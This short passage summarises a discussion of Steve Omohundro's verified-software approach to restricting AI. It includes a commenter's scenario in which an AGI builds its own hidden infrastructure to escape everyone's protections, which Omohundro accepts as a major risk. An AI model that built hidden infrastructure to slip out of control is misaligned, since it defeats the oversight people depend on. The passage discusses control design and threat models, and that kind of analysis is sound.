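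Verified software restricts an AI only on machines that run that software. One commenter told Omohundro that an AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place and ignore everyone else's protections. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous.
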